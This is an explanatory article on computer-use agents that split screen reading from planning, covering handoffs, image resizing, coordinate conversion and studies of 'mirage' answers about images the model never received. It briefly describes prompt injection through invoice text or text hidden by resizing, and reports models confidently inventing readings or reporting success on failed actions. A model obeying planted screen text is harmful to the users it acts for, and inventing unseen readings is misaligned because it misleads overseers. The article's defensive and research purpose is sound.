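# Perception sub-agents in AI pipelines: how screen understanding passes between models and where it fails

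## What a perception sub-agent is and why agents use one

A perception sub-agent is a vision-and-language model (one that takes images and text as input and produces text) that reads screens for another model and reports what it finds. It is part of a computer-use agent, an AI system that does tasks on a computer or phone by looking at the display and then clicking, typing and scrolling. Some of these agents use a single model for everything, while others use one model to read the screen and another, the planner, to decide what to do. The planner may have to choose an action without receiving the screen itself, in which case its only information about the screen is the first model's report.

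Most computer-use agents run the same loop. The software around the model captures the screen, usually as a screenshot, and a model reads it. The planner, which holds the user's task, decides on the next action, and the software carries it out as a mouse or keyboard event. The agent then reads the screen again. At this step, *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) prompts a model with the screen from before the action and the current one, and asks whether the action had a visible effect. The survey *OS Agents* (2025) divides a typical agent into perception, planning, memory and action, with memory storing information and experience as the agent works.

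A model can get the text of a label without reading pixels, from either the accessibility tree or the document object model (DOM). The accessibility tree is a structured list of controls, with their names and states, that programs expose and that screen readers and other assistive tools rely on. The DOM is the browser's structured representation of a web page. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) warn in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that the accessibility tree is incomplete. Web code can remove items from it, and a visible region may be missing or appear as an empty container.

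Grounding means turning a description of a control ("the Approve button for this invoice") into its position or identity on the screen, because a mouse click requires coordinates. The handoff is the text, list, coordinates or answer that the perception sub-agent sends to the planner.

In a hypothetical example, an agent working in a company's accounts software must approve invoice 4471, for $1,250.00, only if its status is "Verified" and its auto-pay switch is off. The decision is simple, but the agent must first read the invoice number, amount, status and switch position, and match all four to the same invoice.

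### Four arrangements

Developers divide this work in four main ways, which differ in what each model receives.

| Arrangement | What the planner receives | What the other model receives | Handoff for invoice 4471 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model agent | The screen, as pixels, accessibility tree or both | There is no other model | None |
| Planner with a grounding model | Usually the screen | The screen and a description of one control | Coordinates of the "Approve" button |
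| Text-only planner with a describing model | Text only | The screen, often with a question | "Invoice 4471, $1,250.00, Verified, auto-pay off" |
| Planner with an isolated reader | Nothing from the screen, or a masked copy | The full screen and a limited query | True-or-false values and coordinates, which the software running the plan uses |

The single-model agent is the default on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks with scripts that check the result. Its standard prompt, which *Just Do It!?* (2025) reproduces, tells one model to predict the next action from the screenshot and the accessibility tree and to write it as code that drives the mouse and keyboard. Some models work without the accessibility tree. *ScienceBoard* (2025) describes UI-TARS as taking only screenshots as input. In a single-model agent, the model that reads "Verified" on the screen also decides to approve, so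 it can look at the same screenshot again if the task turns out to depend on a detail it missed.

A planner that works with a grounding model usually still sees the screen itself, and delegates the job of locating the element to act on. The planner in *LocalLSTC* (2026), for example, receives the current screenshot along with the task, the current subgoal, a condensed history and feedback from earlier steps. This division of labour goes back at least to *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (2024), which tested its grounding model, UGround, on descriptions written by a separate planning model.

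In *InfantAgent-Next* (Lei, Kang and colleagues, 2025), the model driving the agent names the target and describes its position and shape. A grounding model takes that description and the full screenshot and returns a point. The software crops the screenshot around the point and runs the grounding model again with the same description, repeating this for a set number of rounds before it clicks. The grounding model's output is a pair of coordinates, with no indication of how certain the model is. *JarvisGUI* (2026) prints the prompt it uses for one grounding model, Qwen3-VL, which follows that model's official settings and includes an instruction to guess the most likely element if unsure where to click. The planner therefore gets a click position whether or not the grounding model recognised the button.

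When the planner accepts only text, a vision-and-language model must describe the screen in words. The planner can ask follow-up questions, but only about details it has reason to check. If the description of the invoice leaves out the auto-pay switch, a careful planner that still has the user's condition in its context will ask about the switch. A planner may not ask if the description it receives is "ready for approval".

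The strictest division of work gives the planner no access to the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a complete program before anyone captures a screen, with a branch for each situation it can foresee. An interpreter runs the program and calls an isolated vision-and-language model to describe the screen or find a control. A further model call then checks the description against a condition the planner predicted, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and returns true or false. The interpreter uses that result to pick a branch. The aim is security, since text on the screen cannot add steps to a plan that already exists. However, the planner has to anticipate many more situations. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, against 5 and 4 for an earlier benchmark in which agents use text-based tools, and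 the design kept at most 57% of frontier models' performance on OSWorld.

Seip and colleagues let the planner see a screenshot in which software has masked every part it can't establish as trusted. The isolated model reads the whole screen and must answer in a type that the planner requests, such as a web address. The planner receives this answer as a variable that it can pass along but can't read until a separate check clears the answer.

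### A product sold for the role: Nemotron 3 Nano Omni

The chip maker NVIDIA released an open model, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, on 28 April 2026 and markets it for this job. In a developer post, NVIDIA calls it a "multimodal perception and context sub-agent" and pairs it with the company's larger Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra models for execution and planning. According to the launch post, it can also work alongside proprietary cloud models.

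The label 30B-A3B describes a mixture-of-experts design. The network has about 30 billion parameters but routes each token (a fragment of a word or a piece of an image) through only about 3 billion of them. This reduces the computation per token, but not the memory needed to hold the weights. NVIDIA's model card, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni 30B A3B Reasoning BF16*, lists images, video, audio and text as inputs and text as the only output. That text can be JSON (a standard structured format) or a tool call (a request for the surrounding software to run a function). The card lists English as the only supported language.

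NVIDIA's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), describes how the model processes images. The model cuts each image into 1,024 to 13,312 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, then reduces their number fourfold before they reach the language model. By that arithmetic, a 1920×1080 screen makes about 8,100 patches and some 2,000 tokens, so it fits without shrinking. According to the launch post, H Company, a developer of computer-use agents, runs its agent at that native resolution. Training included about 7,000 reinforcement-learning prompts in which the model had to predict where to click on a screenshot, with a reward that fell as the distance from the target grew. It also included a small set of unanswerable or mismatched prompts meant to teach the model to abstain.

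According to the technical report, the model scores 47.4% on OSWorld, compared with 11.1% for its predecessor and 29.0% for Qwen3-Omni, an open model of the same size. This is a large gain, but OSWorld tests whether a model completes whole tasks, and the ScreenSpot tests, also in the report, measure how well it locates controls. Neither measures how accurately the model would report what is on the screen to a separate planner, which is the role it is marketed for.

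In its launch post, NVIDIA credits H Company's integration with a "significant leap" on OSWorld but gives no figure. *Holotron3* (2026), which H Company published on the day of the model's release, reports 76.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the same benchmark, against 49.8% for the NVIDIA model as released. H Company trained the model further, on 52 billion tokens of its own data mixture, into a single-model agent that perceives and acts by itself, which it calls a policy model. The extra training barely improved the model's ability to locate controls on ScreenSpot-Pro (55.4% to 55.9%) and modestly improved its score on OSWorld-G, another grounding test (67.3% to 72.0%). Most of the 27-point gain therefore probably came from better choices of action over many steps, though neither grounding test covers reading a status word or an amount.

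H Company, the showcase customer for a perception sub-agent, has since gone further in the same direction and, in practice, built agents that don't pass screen understanding to a separate model. Its *Computer-use Agents* (July 2026) claims 80.4% on OSWorld-Verified for its Holo models, and its developer site now offers Holo4 as one model for screens, code and tools.

NVIDIA advertises up to nine times the throughput of other open models of this kind, but the technical report compares its model with only one, Qwen3-Omni. Both ran on one NVIDIA B200 chip and delivered 50 tokens per second to each user. NVIDIA ran its own model at about 5 bits per weight and Qwen3-Omni at 8. The throughput advantage was ninefold for long videos of 512 frames and 7.5-fold for a batch of 32 document-sized images. Neither test resembles the typical workload of a screen agent, which sends one screenshot and needs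 a short answer.

H Company's measurements are closer to this use case. On an agent workload, its version of the model processed about 30% more tokens per second than its earlier Holo3, with about 27% lower latency. In its browser product, the model's time per step fell from 2.0 to 1.7 seconds. These gains are useful but far from ninefold, and they are measured against a different baseline. *Run Highly Efficient Multimodal Agentic AI with NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, a post on the site of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, repeats the ninefold claim and also claims "20% higher multimodal intelligence". NVIDIA's Nemotron team wrote the post, so it isn't independent confirmation. Every performance figure here for the model and its H Company derivative comes from a company that makes it or sells products built on it.

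### Why developers split the work

The most obvious reason to use a perception sub-agent is cost. Each turn brings a new screenshot, and Lei and colleagues allowed their agent 50 steps per task. At 2,000 tokens per screenshot, a full run uses 100,000 tokens for screenshots alone. A small model can process them more cheaply than a large planner, which then reads a short text report instead of each screenshot. The savings depend on how often the agent has to look at the screen and how long the reports are, because each report also requires an extra model call.

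A small model is also faster. Gautier Cloix, H Company's chief executive, argues in NVIDIA's launch post that a useful agent can't wait seconds for a model to interpret a screen. But splitting the agent adds a second model call in sequence, so the split agent is faster only if the small model saves more time than the extra call takes.

Some developers split the work because no single model was good at both planning and locating where to click. Lei and colleagues observed in 2025 that the strongest general models could plan but often missed the target when they clicked (GPT-4o scored 0.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro), while grounding models hit the target but reasoned poorly. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for planning and the small UI-TARS-1.5-7B for grounding, and reached 35.3% on OSWorld, a good result at the time. This reason for splitting the work has weakened as single models have improved. Nemotron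 3 Nano Omni scores 57.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro with its reasoning mode on, and H Company's single-model agent scores more than twice 35.3% on a later version of OSWorld.

A team may prefer a particular language model as its planner because of its reasoning, price or licence. If that model accepts only text, another component has to process the screen.

Privacy is another reason to use a perception sub-agent, because an organisation can run a small open model on its own machines. The most compressed version of Nemotron 3 Nano Omni takes up 21 GB and runs on a single RTX 5090 graphics card. NVIDIA's developer post describes a set-up that uses OpenClaw, a program that can also pass image descriptions to a planner. The agents run in a sandbox, and the user's video never leaves local infrastructure. This keeps the images private, but if the planner runs in someone else's cloud, the handoff still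 sends the invoice number, amount and status there. A thorough description can reveal as much as the screenshot would.

Foerster and colleagues chose their design for isolation. Unlike developers with the other motives, a developer who wants isolation accepts a less capable agent in return for a planner that hostile text cannot reach.

However, NVIDIA itself argues in its launch post that agents with separate models for vision, speech and language lose time and context as data passes from one to the next, and that such chains add cost and inaccuracies. The post includes no measurement of the inaccuracies, but the mechanism is plausible because each model works from a summary of the previous model's input, and later models can't recover what the summary left out. NVIDIA's remedy is to merge the perception models into one. This removes the handoffs between vision, speech and text, but not the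 handoff from the merged model to the planner. The vLLM post describes the merged model as feeding "structured understanding" to the agents downstream. If handoffs lose context, this one does too, and the agent's action depends on it.

### Where a wrong reading can enter

In this example, the invoice agent uses one model to describe the screen and a text-only model to plan. A single-model agent would avoid the handoff error in the list below, but the other errors could still occur.

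1. The capture shows the wrong window, or the software shrinks it until "Unverified" and "Verified" are hard to tell apart, or the image never reaches the model.
2. The model misreads a word or a figure, such as $1,520.00 as $1,250.00.
3. It reads everything correctly and attaches it to the wrong row, so that invoice 4471 gets the status of invoice 4417.
4. The auto-pay switch has no text on it, only a position and a colour, and the model gets its state backwards.
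5. The handoff drops a condition. "Invoice 4471 is verified and ready to approve" leaves out auto-pay, and the planner takes the omission to mean that the switch is off.
6. Grounding returns the coordinates of an "Approve" button one row down.
7. The status changes, or a dialog opens over the button, after the capture and before the click.
8. The supplier wrote some of the text on the invoice, and a note in it poses as an instruction or as a status label.
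9. On the second look, the model takes "Approval failed" for "Approved" and the agent reports success, or it misses a real confirmation and the agent approves the payment again.

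## Getting the screen to the model: capture, resizing and missing images

Before a model can read an invoice on the screen, the software around it has to capture the screen, perhaps crop the image, shrink it to a size the model accepts, attach it to a request, and send that request to a model that can process images. Ordinary code does all of this, and when it fails, it often raises no error and the model still returns a status, an amount or a pair of coordinates.

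### From display to image tokens

A screenshot can leave out things that a person at the same screen would see. Anthropic's guide *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of dropdown menus that the operating system draws outside the browser's page area. A screenshot of the page doesn't include these menus, so the model seems to fail at using a menu that isn't in its image. Capture can also fail entirely, for instance because the display is locked. In that case, the sample code in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* returns an explicit error message instead of an image.

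Like Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, Anthropic's and OpenAI's current models process an image in patches, and both companies limit its size. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* counts each 28×28-pixel patch as one token, so the number of tokens is the image's width divided by 28, rounded up, times its height divided by 28, rounded up. Anthropic's standard-tier models accept up to 1,568 pixels on a side and 1,568 tokens, and its high-resolution tier allows 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens. If the invoice agent works on a 2560×1440 screen, a full screenshot takes 92 × 52 = 4,784 tokens, exactly the high-resolution limit. A standard-tier model would receive the same screen at 1456×819.

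OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and lets the developer choose a level of detail. For GPT-6 Astra, "original" keeps the screenshot at full size, "high" allows up to 2,500 patches, and "low" shrinks the image to fit within 512×512. The invoice screen needs 3,600 patches, so "high" shrinks it somewhat and "low" reduces it to 512×288, a fifth of its original width. By default, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 use the "original" sizing and GPT-5.4 uses "high". A team that relies on the default and switches its perception sub-agent to GPT-5.4 can therefore shrink its screenshots without changing anything else. OpenAI's *Computer use* recommends "original" for screenshots because it improves click accuracy.

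Providers also differ in whether they tell the developer about resizing. In ordinary image requests, Anthropic shrinks oversized images silently unless the developer sets an option to return an error instead. Its current computer-use toolset rejects oversized screenshots, whereas the previous version shrank them silently. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shrinks images itself before sending them. It reduces a 3456×2234 capture from a MacBook Pro to about 1372×887, and users can't change the target size.

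### Converting a click back to the screen

When a model predicts a click, its coordinates usually refer to the image it received, which may be smaller than the screen. The software has to convert them:

screen x = image x × (screen width ÷ image width)

screen y = image y × (screen height ÷ image height)

If the software resizes the 2560×1440 screen to 1280×720, the width and height ratios are both 2. If the model then places the "Approve" button at (612, 403), that corresponds to (1224, 806) on the original screen.

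Google's Gemini models instead return positions on a scale from 0 to 1000 in each direction, whatever the screen size. The software then divides by 1000 and multiplies by the screen's width or height. The button is at about (478, 560) on this scale, and Google's sample code converts that to (1223, 806). Rounding shifts the position by one pixel here, which is harmless for a button.

Mixing up the conventions costs far more:

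| What the software does | Where it clicks | Distance from the button |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles (612, 403), as it should | (1224, 806) | None |
| Drops the factor | (612, 403) | 612 pixels left, 403 up |
| Applies the factor twice | (2448, 1612) | Below the bottom of the screen |
| Treats (612, 403) as positions on the 0–1000 scale | (1567, 580) | 343 pixels right, 226 up |
| Treats (478, 560) from a 0–1000 model as pixels and doubles them | (956, 1120) | 268 pixels left, 314 down |

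Without the factor, every click lands too close to the top-left corner of the screen. The error grows with distance from that corner, so a developer who tests the agent on a menu at the top left may not notice it. Anthropic's sample code rejects clicks outside the display, which would stop the click in the table where the factor is applied twice. It would not catch this mistake for targets in the top-left quarter of the screen, or any of the other faults in the table. In a list of invoices, any of these misplaced clicks could land on a control for another invoice.

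The scaling factor has to come from the coordinate space that mouse events use, which can differ from the screenshot's resolution on high-density displays. Anthropic warns that screenshots on Macs often have two pixels for each unit of mouse position. If the capture is 2560×1440 but the mouse moves in a 1280×720 space, (612, 403) is already correct and should not be doubled.

When software crops a screenshot before sending it to a model, it has to add the crop's offset to the coordinates the model returns. Suppose it cuts out a 640×360 pixel region whose top-left corner is at (900, 700), enlarges it to 1280×720 and sends it to a grounding model, which returns (648, 212). The software halves those numbers to (324, 106) and adds the corner to get (1224, 806). If the software crops repeatedly, as in Lei and colleagues' design, each round needs its own offset. With Claude's zoom function, the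 model still gives coordinates for the full screenshot after zooming, so adding the offset would be an error.

Even padding can cause clicks to land in the wrong place. Anthropic pads the right and bottom edges of every image until each dimension is a multiple of 28 pixels, so a 1456×819 screenshot becomes 1456×840. If a developer divides the model's y-coordinate by 840 instead of 819, clicks near the bottom of a 1440-pixel-high screen land about 36 pixels too high, enough to hit the row above in a dense table.

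### What resizing removes

No conversion can restore detail that resizing has removed. In Anthropic's example, a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840×2160 display shrinks to about 5 pixels at 1280×720. Thin lines fade the most. When software halves an image by averaging, each block of four pixels becomes one, so a black line one pixel wide on a white background turns mid-grey. If the image shrinks by a factor of three, the line keeps a third of its contrast. The ring around a selected option, the decimal point in $1,250.00 and the edge of the auto-pay switch's knob are all this small. The model then divides the resized image into patches, and a patch 28 pixels high can span two lines of small text.

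Anthropic reports a "significant accuracy degradation" in clicking when screenshots exceed its limits, but publishes no figures. It also advises against sending images below 960×540. It tried splitting screenshots into tiles and changing the resizing algorithm, but neither consistently improved clicking. These tests don't show whether tiles would help a model read an amount, because a button is still recognisable at sizes where its label isn't legible.

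A more direct remedy is to crop the status, amount and switch from the full-size capture. Claude can request such a crop through its zoom function, but it has to recognise that it needs one. Anthropic advises developers to ask about a specific region if the model isn't zooming. A planner's request to its perception sub-agent to "describe the screen" does little to prompt a zoom. Increasing the text size in the application also works.

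Compression can do similar damage. According to Nous Research's *Vision & Image Paste*, the open-source assistant Hermes Agent reduces images to about 256 KB by default when its vision tool passes them directly to the main model. Dense phone screenshots of tables can become unreadable at that size, and Nous Research suggests raising the limit if the model keeps calling figures "unreadable". Calling them unreadable is at least better than misreading them without reporting a problem. Attackers can also exploit resizing by hiding text that appears only in the smaller image.

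### When the image goes to the wrong model, or to none

Hermes Agent decides where to send an image by checking whether the main model accepts images. If it does, the agent sends it the pixels. Otherwise an auxiliary vision model writes a description, and the main model receives only that text. But if the user's settings name a specific auxiliary vision model, the agent uses descriptions even when the main model could process the image itself. A user who adds one hoping for better image handling may not realise that this splits a single-model agent into a vision model that describes images and a planner that receives only text.

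In some coding assistants, the main model reads images by calling a separate vision server as a tool. The developer of one such server recommends saving the image in a local folder and giving its file name in the conversation. In every client except Claude Code, a pasted image doesn't reach that server, because the client by default converts it and sends it straight to the main model. This defeats the server's purpose if the user chose it because the main model reads images poorly or not at all.

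Other routing faults lose the image. When Hermes Agent runs on a remote machine, it checks that machine's clipboard, so it can't find a screenshot the user has copied locally. If a provider doesn't support an image's format, the agent may replace the image with a short text note and send the rest of the message. Its session database records each attached image only as "[screenshot]", although the agent keeps a copy of the image elsewhere. When the agent rebuilt a conversation from the database, the model used to receive only this placeholder, so it guessed if the user asked about an earlier photo. Nous Research has since made the agent resend the most recent images from the saved copies, but older ones still appear as placeholders. OpenClaw deliberately lets a reply go ahead when image understanding fails.

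### Answers about images that never arrived

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) named this kind of guess a "mirage", a confident description of an image that the model never received. They distinguish it from the more familiar hallucination, in which a model adds a false detail to a real image.

Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories. The questions cover subjects such as chest X-rays, circuit diagrams, licence plates and handwritten notes. The researchers sent them, with no image attached, to several versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The researchers counted any answer that did neither as a mirage.

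When given only the question, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average across the categories. The researchers then added a common instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data". This raised the rate for all but one of the models with extended reasoning, and most models reached 90–100%. In a third condition, they told the models there was one attachment, which also raised the rates sharply. Models noticed missing images more often in the companies' own chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces, but mentioning an attachment removed that advantage.

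The second and third conditions resemble how a perception sub-agent works. Its software typically sends a fixed prompt asking for an answer based on a screenshot, even if the screenshot failed to attach.

The answers were specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number, BYR 3342, and said a crowd had 98 people. When asked what language a newspaper was in, it answered Spanish at one reasoning setting and Chinese at another, and quoted headlines or phrases to support each answer. A model could invent an invoice amount just as easily.

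The exact rates need some caution. The scoring rule counts any answer that expresses no doubt, so a vague reply could be counted as a mirage. With ten questions per category, a single answer moves the rate by ten percentage points. None of the categories is about software screens, and the models date from 2025. Still, the test shows that a missing image doesn't reliably produce an error or a refusal, so an agent can't depend on either to reveal the problem.

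Asadi and colleagues conclude that if an upload fails, or software drops an image inside a larger agent workflow, the model may invent a plausible reading and pass it to the next agent without any sign of an error. They didn't run such a pipeline, but the model receives the same input whether a researcher or a bug removed the image.

Developers also cannot assume that invented readings will be cautious. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each. The model named a disease more often than it answered "normal" or "no diagnosis", and heart attack and melanoma were among the most common diagnoses.

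Three further experiments tested how well image benchmarks measure sight. When the researchers removed the images from six benchmarks, four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy, averaged over the six. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested, so the model answers differently when it assumes an image is there. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. It beat the leading vision models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

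Finally, the researchers removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated about three-quarters of the questions across three benchmarks. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Part of that drop comes from the filter, which also discards questions that a model answered correctly by luck. Even so, a high score on a benchmark of image questions is weak evidence that a perception sub-agent is reading the screen.

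### Why models answer anyway

Two later papers look for the cause, one inside the model and one in its training. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, which this time had received the images. It labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same answer without the image, and non-mirage if, without the image, the model answered that it couldn't tell. It compared slightly reworded versions of the same question that produced different labels.

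In the tests on closely matched questions, a linear probe on one set of activations was right 57–75% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Probes that compared two matched answers reached 71–97%. An agent in use has only one answer to judge, so the lower figures are a better guide to how well an alarm might work. The labels are also indirect, because a model can read "Verified" correctly from a screenshot and still give the same answer when the screenshot is missing.

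Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirages. In some, the model builds a false image internally, and in others it answers from patterns in the text without representing an image. They leave the causal test to future work.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to training. A standard training objective rewards a model for predicting the right answer. They calculate how much worse the best model that ignores images does than the best model that uses them:

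loss without image − loss with image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H is the uncertainty about the answer A that remains given either the question Q alone or both the question and the image V. The difference between the two is the information the image adds, which is small when the question makes the answer predictable. If auto-pay is off on 95% of invoices, a model that ignores the screen loses at most 0.29 bits of information per question about the switch, compared with 1 bit if auto-pay is off on half of them.

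Their second argument is that the usual training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never penalises a model for answering in those cases. They suggest that the model answers as if it had seen the image most likely to accompany the question. For the invoice agent, a question that mentions $1,250.00 and "Verified" would then make the model likely to report exactly those values.

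To test the idea, they trained models on 3,000 questions, each paired with its real image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. The correct response to the last three was to decline. Across ten base models, the share of mirages on invalid images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Generic refusal training didn't have this effect. Neither did their first mathematical remedy on its own, which compared right and wrong images without teaching the model to decline. These results support the missing-examples explanation more than the loss-based one. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni's training addresses the same gap with a small set of unanswerable and mismatched prompts.

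The training eliminated mirages on black images. Most of the remaining errors involved a wrong image of the same kind as the right one, such as a screenshot of invoice 4417 in the invoice agent's case. The training also made models refuse valid images. Across four training runs of one model with different random seeds, the rate of false refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25%. A perception sub-agent that refused a quarter of its screenshots would lose much of the speed and cost advantage that justified using it.

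### Checks that need no model

Ordinary code can catch several of these faults before any model receives a question. The check for a missing image should run last, after the client has converted attachments and trimmed the history, because either step can drop an image. By Anthropic's formula, a 1280×720 screenshot uses 46 × 26 = 1,196 tokens, so a request with far fewer tokens than expected has probably lost its image. Anthropic's token-counting service gives a request's total before the model runs.

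The software can detect a blank image by measuring how much the pixel values vary, since a locked display or a page that hasn't loaded may produce a single colour. It should also compare the image's width and height with the values used in the coordinate conversion, and set the provider's interface to reject oversized images where that option exists. The last two checks together catch a changed display and a switch to a model with different limits.

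Each capture needs a timestamp and an identifier. Anthropic recommends sending metadata such as the time with each screenshot, but code should compare that time with the time of the agent's last action and reject any older capture. Even after a recent capture, the screen can change before the click. The perception sub-agent's report should include the identifier of the capture it describes, so that the planner can't pair an old report with a new screen.

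A second identifier should tie the capture to the right record. Google's sample code sends the address of the current page with every screenshot. If the accounts software puts the invoice number in that address, the agent can compare the number with 4471 without calling a model. This check catches the mismatch that remained most common after Ahmed and colleagues' training, where a genuine image of the right kind shows the wrong item.

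A current, full-size screenshot of the right invoice passes all of these checks even if the word "Verified" is six pixels high. The software can guard against this by setting a minimum text size in the application or always sending a full-resolution crop of the fields the decision depends on.

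## Errors in reading the screen and locating controls

A perception sub-agent can receive a sharp, current screenshot of the right invoice and still report it wrongly. Its errors fall into four kinds:

| Error | Example in the accounts software | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Misread text or number | The model reads "4417" as "4471" | The planner checks its conditions against another invoice |
| Wrong state | The model reports auto-pay as off when it is on, or a confirmation dialog as closed when it is open | The planner approves an invoice it should leave alone, or orders clicks that the dialog blocks |
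| Missed or invented control | The model overlooks "Approve" in a row's three-dot menu, or reports an "Approve" button where there is only "Reject" | The planner gives up, or asks for a click on a button that doesn't exist |
| Right control, wrong position | The model picks the right "Approve" button but returns a point 40 pixels too low | The click lands on the next invoice's button or on empty space |

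To a planner that sees only text, a misreading looks the same as a mirage, although here the model did receive the image.

### How often agents make each error

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, sorted the failures of a single-model agent running GPT-5.4-mini into four modes:

- **Visual state misunderstanding:** the model misreads the visible screen, for example by taking a closed menu for an open one.
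- **Grounding error:** the model intends the right target, but its click or drag misses.
- **Hidden operation blindness:** the agent needs a control that stays out of sight until another action reveals it, such as a command inside a menu, and doesn't find it.
- **Cognitive failure:** the model misunderstands the task or its own progress, for example by assuming that a failed action worked.

The agent ran on 316 OSWorld tasks and 50 tasks from WebForge, a browser benchmark, with up to 50 steps per task. It was also tested on AgentNetBench, which shows the model recorded screenshots and compares each proposed action with the correct one. A judge built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then examined the failures using the task instructions, the model's reasoning, its actions and the screenshots. It labelled whole tasks on OSWorld and WebForge and single actions on AgentNetBench. A failure could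 receive several labels, so the shares don't add up to 100%. The judge was instructed to calculate them over all tasks or actions, including successful ones.

On OSWorld, cognitive failure appeared in 82.6% of tasks, visual state misunderstanding in 73.1%, hidden operation blindness in 67.1% and grounding error in 27.5%. The agent succeeded on 18.3% of tasks, so nearly nine in ten failed tasks included visual state misunderstanding and about a third included grounding error. On WebForge, grounding error was the most common mode at 70%, which Choi and colleagues attribute to dense pages with small targets. Hidden operation blindness was lower than on OSWorld, at 8%. On AgentNetBench, the most common mode was visual state misunderstanding, at 45.1% of actions.

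These figures count the tasks that contained each type of error, not the tasks that failed because of it. A run of 50 steps has many chances to receive all four labels. The paper reports no comparison between the judge's labels and human labels, and its categories differ slightly from those in the table above. The judge's instructions put "wrong extraction" under cognitive failure, so a misread amount could be counted there instead of as a perception error.

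In *UIAnchor*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that perception was a larger problem than planning for two small open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and GUI-Owl-7B. They analysed about 1,100 traces (recorded runs) from AndroidWorld, a benchmark covering 20 phone apps, and 2,000 of their own from 32 apps. Element errors (31.5%), click errors (16.7%) and action errors (11.1%) together made up 59.3% of failures, which they interpret as difficulty identifying what to touch and where. Planning accounted for 27.8%, app errors for 7.4% and running out of steps for 5.6%.

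All six percentages match whole counts out of 54 (17, 9, 6, 15, 4 and 3), so the breakdown may rest on as few as 54 failures despite the 3,100 traces. Zhou and colleagues also caution that larger, stronger systems may fail differently. The OSWorld figures don't show whether they do, because Choi and colleagues counted every kind of error in a task, while *UIAnchor* seems to assign one cause to each failure, since its shares add up to 100%.

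Zhou and colleagues also report that models this small did better when fine-tuned for one task instead of two. A model fine-tuned only to choose actions scored 75.4% on action tasks, and one fine-tuned only to reflect on outcomes scored 82.7% on reflection tasks. A single model trained on both scored 56.6% and 70.5%, respectively. This supports using separate specialists on a phone, but it is little evidence about a large model that already does both well.

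### Why a misread state and a missed click need different remedies

If the perception sub-agent reports auto-pay as off when it is on, the agent chooses the wrong button, and a more accurate grounding model won't correct that choice. The agent needs better evidence about the switch, such as a close-up or the "checked" value in the accessibility tree. If the report is right but the click lands one row too low, the agent instead needs a closer view of the button, or an element identifier that lets the software press it without coordinates.

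Choi and colleagues' judge separated the two errors by checking the reasoning before the click. It could label a miss as a grounding error only if the model had named the correct target. This relies on the written reasoning matching the model's actual target. An agent with a separate grounding model leaves a clearer record, because the software can log the description that the planner sent. If the log reads "the Approve button for invoice 4417" and that is the wrong invoice, the mistake happened before grounding.

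In the same study, Choi and colleagues tested a remedy that gave the agent full screenshots from similar past tasks. Visual state misunderstanding fell from 73.1% to 69.6%, but grounding error rose from 27.5% to 36.1%. They attribute this to whole screenshots helping the model recognise its situation but also filling its input with irrelevant detail.

Storing only the region around each past action lowered grounding error to 32.1%, still above the level without any memory. Visual state misunderstanding barely changed, at 68.3%. The full system also limited the examples to those relevant to the current subtask and added a detector that blocks the next action when the agent seems to have gone wrong. With both additions, visual state misunderstanding fell to 32.3%, grounding error fell to 22.5% and task success reached 27.2%. Most of the improvement in reading the state therefore came from choosing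 the examples or catching errors, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

### Switches and checkboxes

*See, Think, Act* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on switches, checkboxes and toggle buttons on phone screens. Each of its 8,184 test items combines a screenshot with an instruction to turn something on or off. In half of the items, the control is already in the requested state and the agent should declare the task complete. In the other half, the agent must click the control.

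GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 40%, though an agent that never clicked would score 50%. When a click was needed, these models nearly always chose to click but hit the control only about 20% of the time, so much of their low score reflects poor grounding. Agents of every kind also tended to click when the state was already correct. If auto-pay is already off, an agent with this bias that is told to make sure it is off could turn it on.

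Two vision-and-language models produced the labels in this test, and a manual check of 200 of them found 91% of the states correct, so even a perfect reader would score only about 91%. Qwen-2-VL-72B, which scored 66.4%, may have benefited from being one of the two labelling models.

Telling open models to check the state first didn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues raised accuracy by more than 30% by training models to write down the current state, then the desired state, and to click only if the two differ.

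They also argue against using a second model to report the state. If that model reads switches badly, its reports don't help, and if it reads them accurately, a developer might as well let it act. This argument is persuasive when both models can do the whole task, but weaker when the planner can't process images or when the model that reads switches accurately can't manage the rest of the task.

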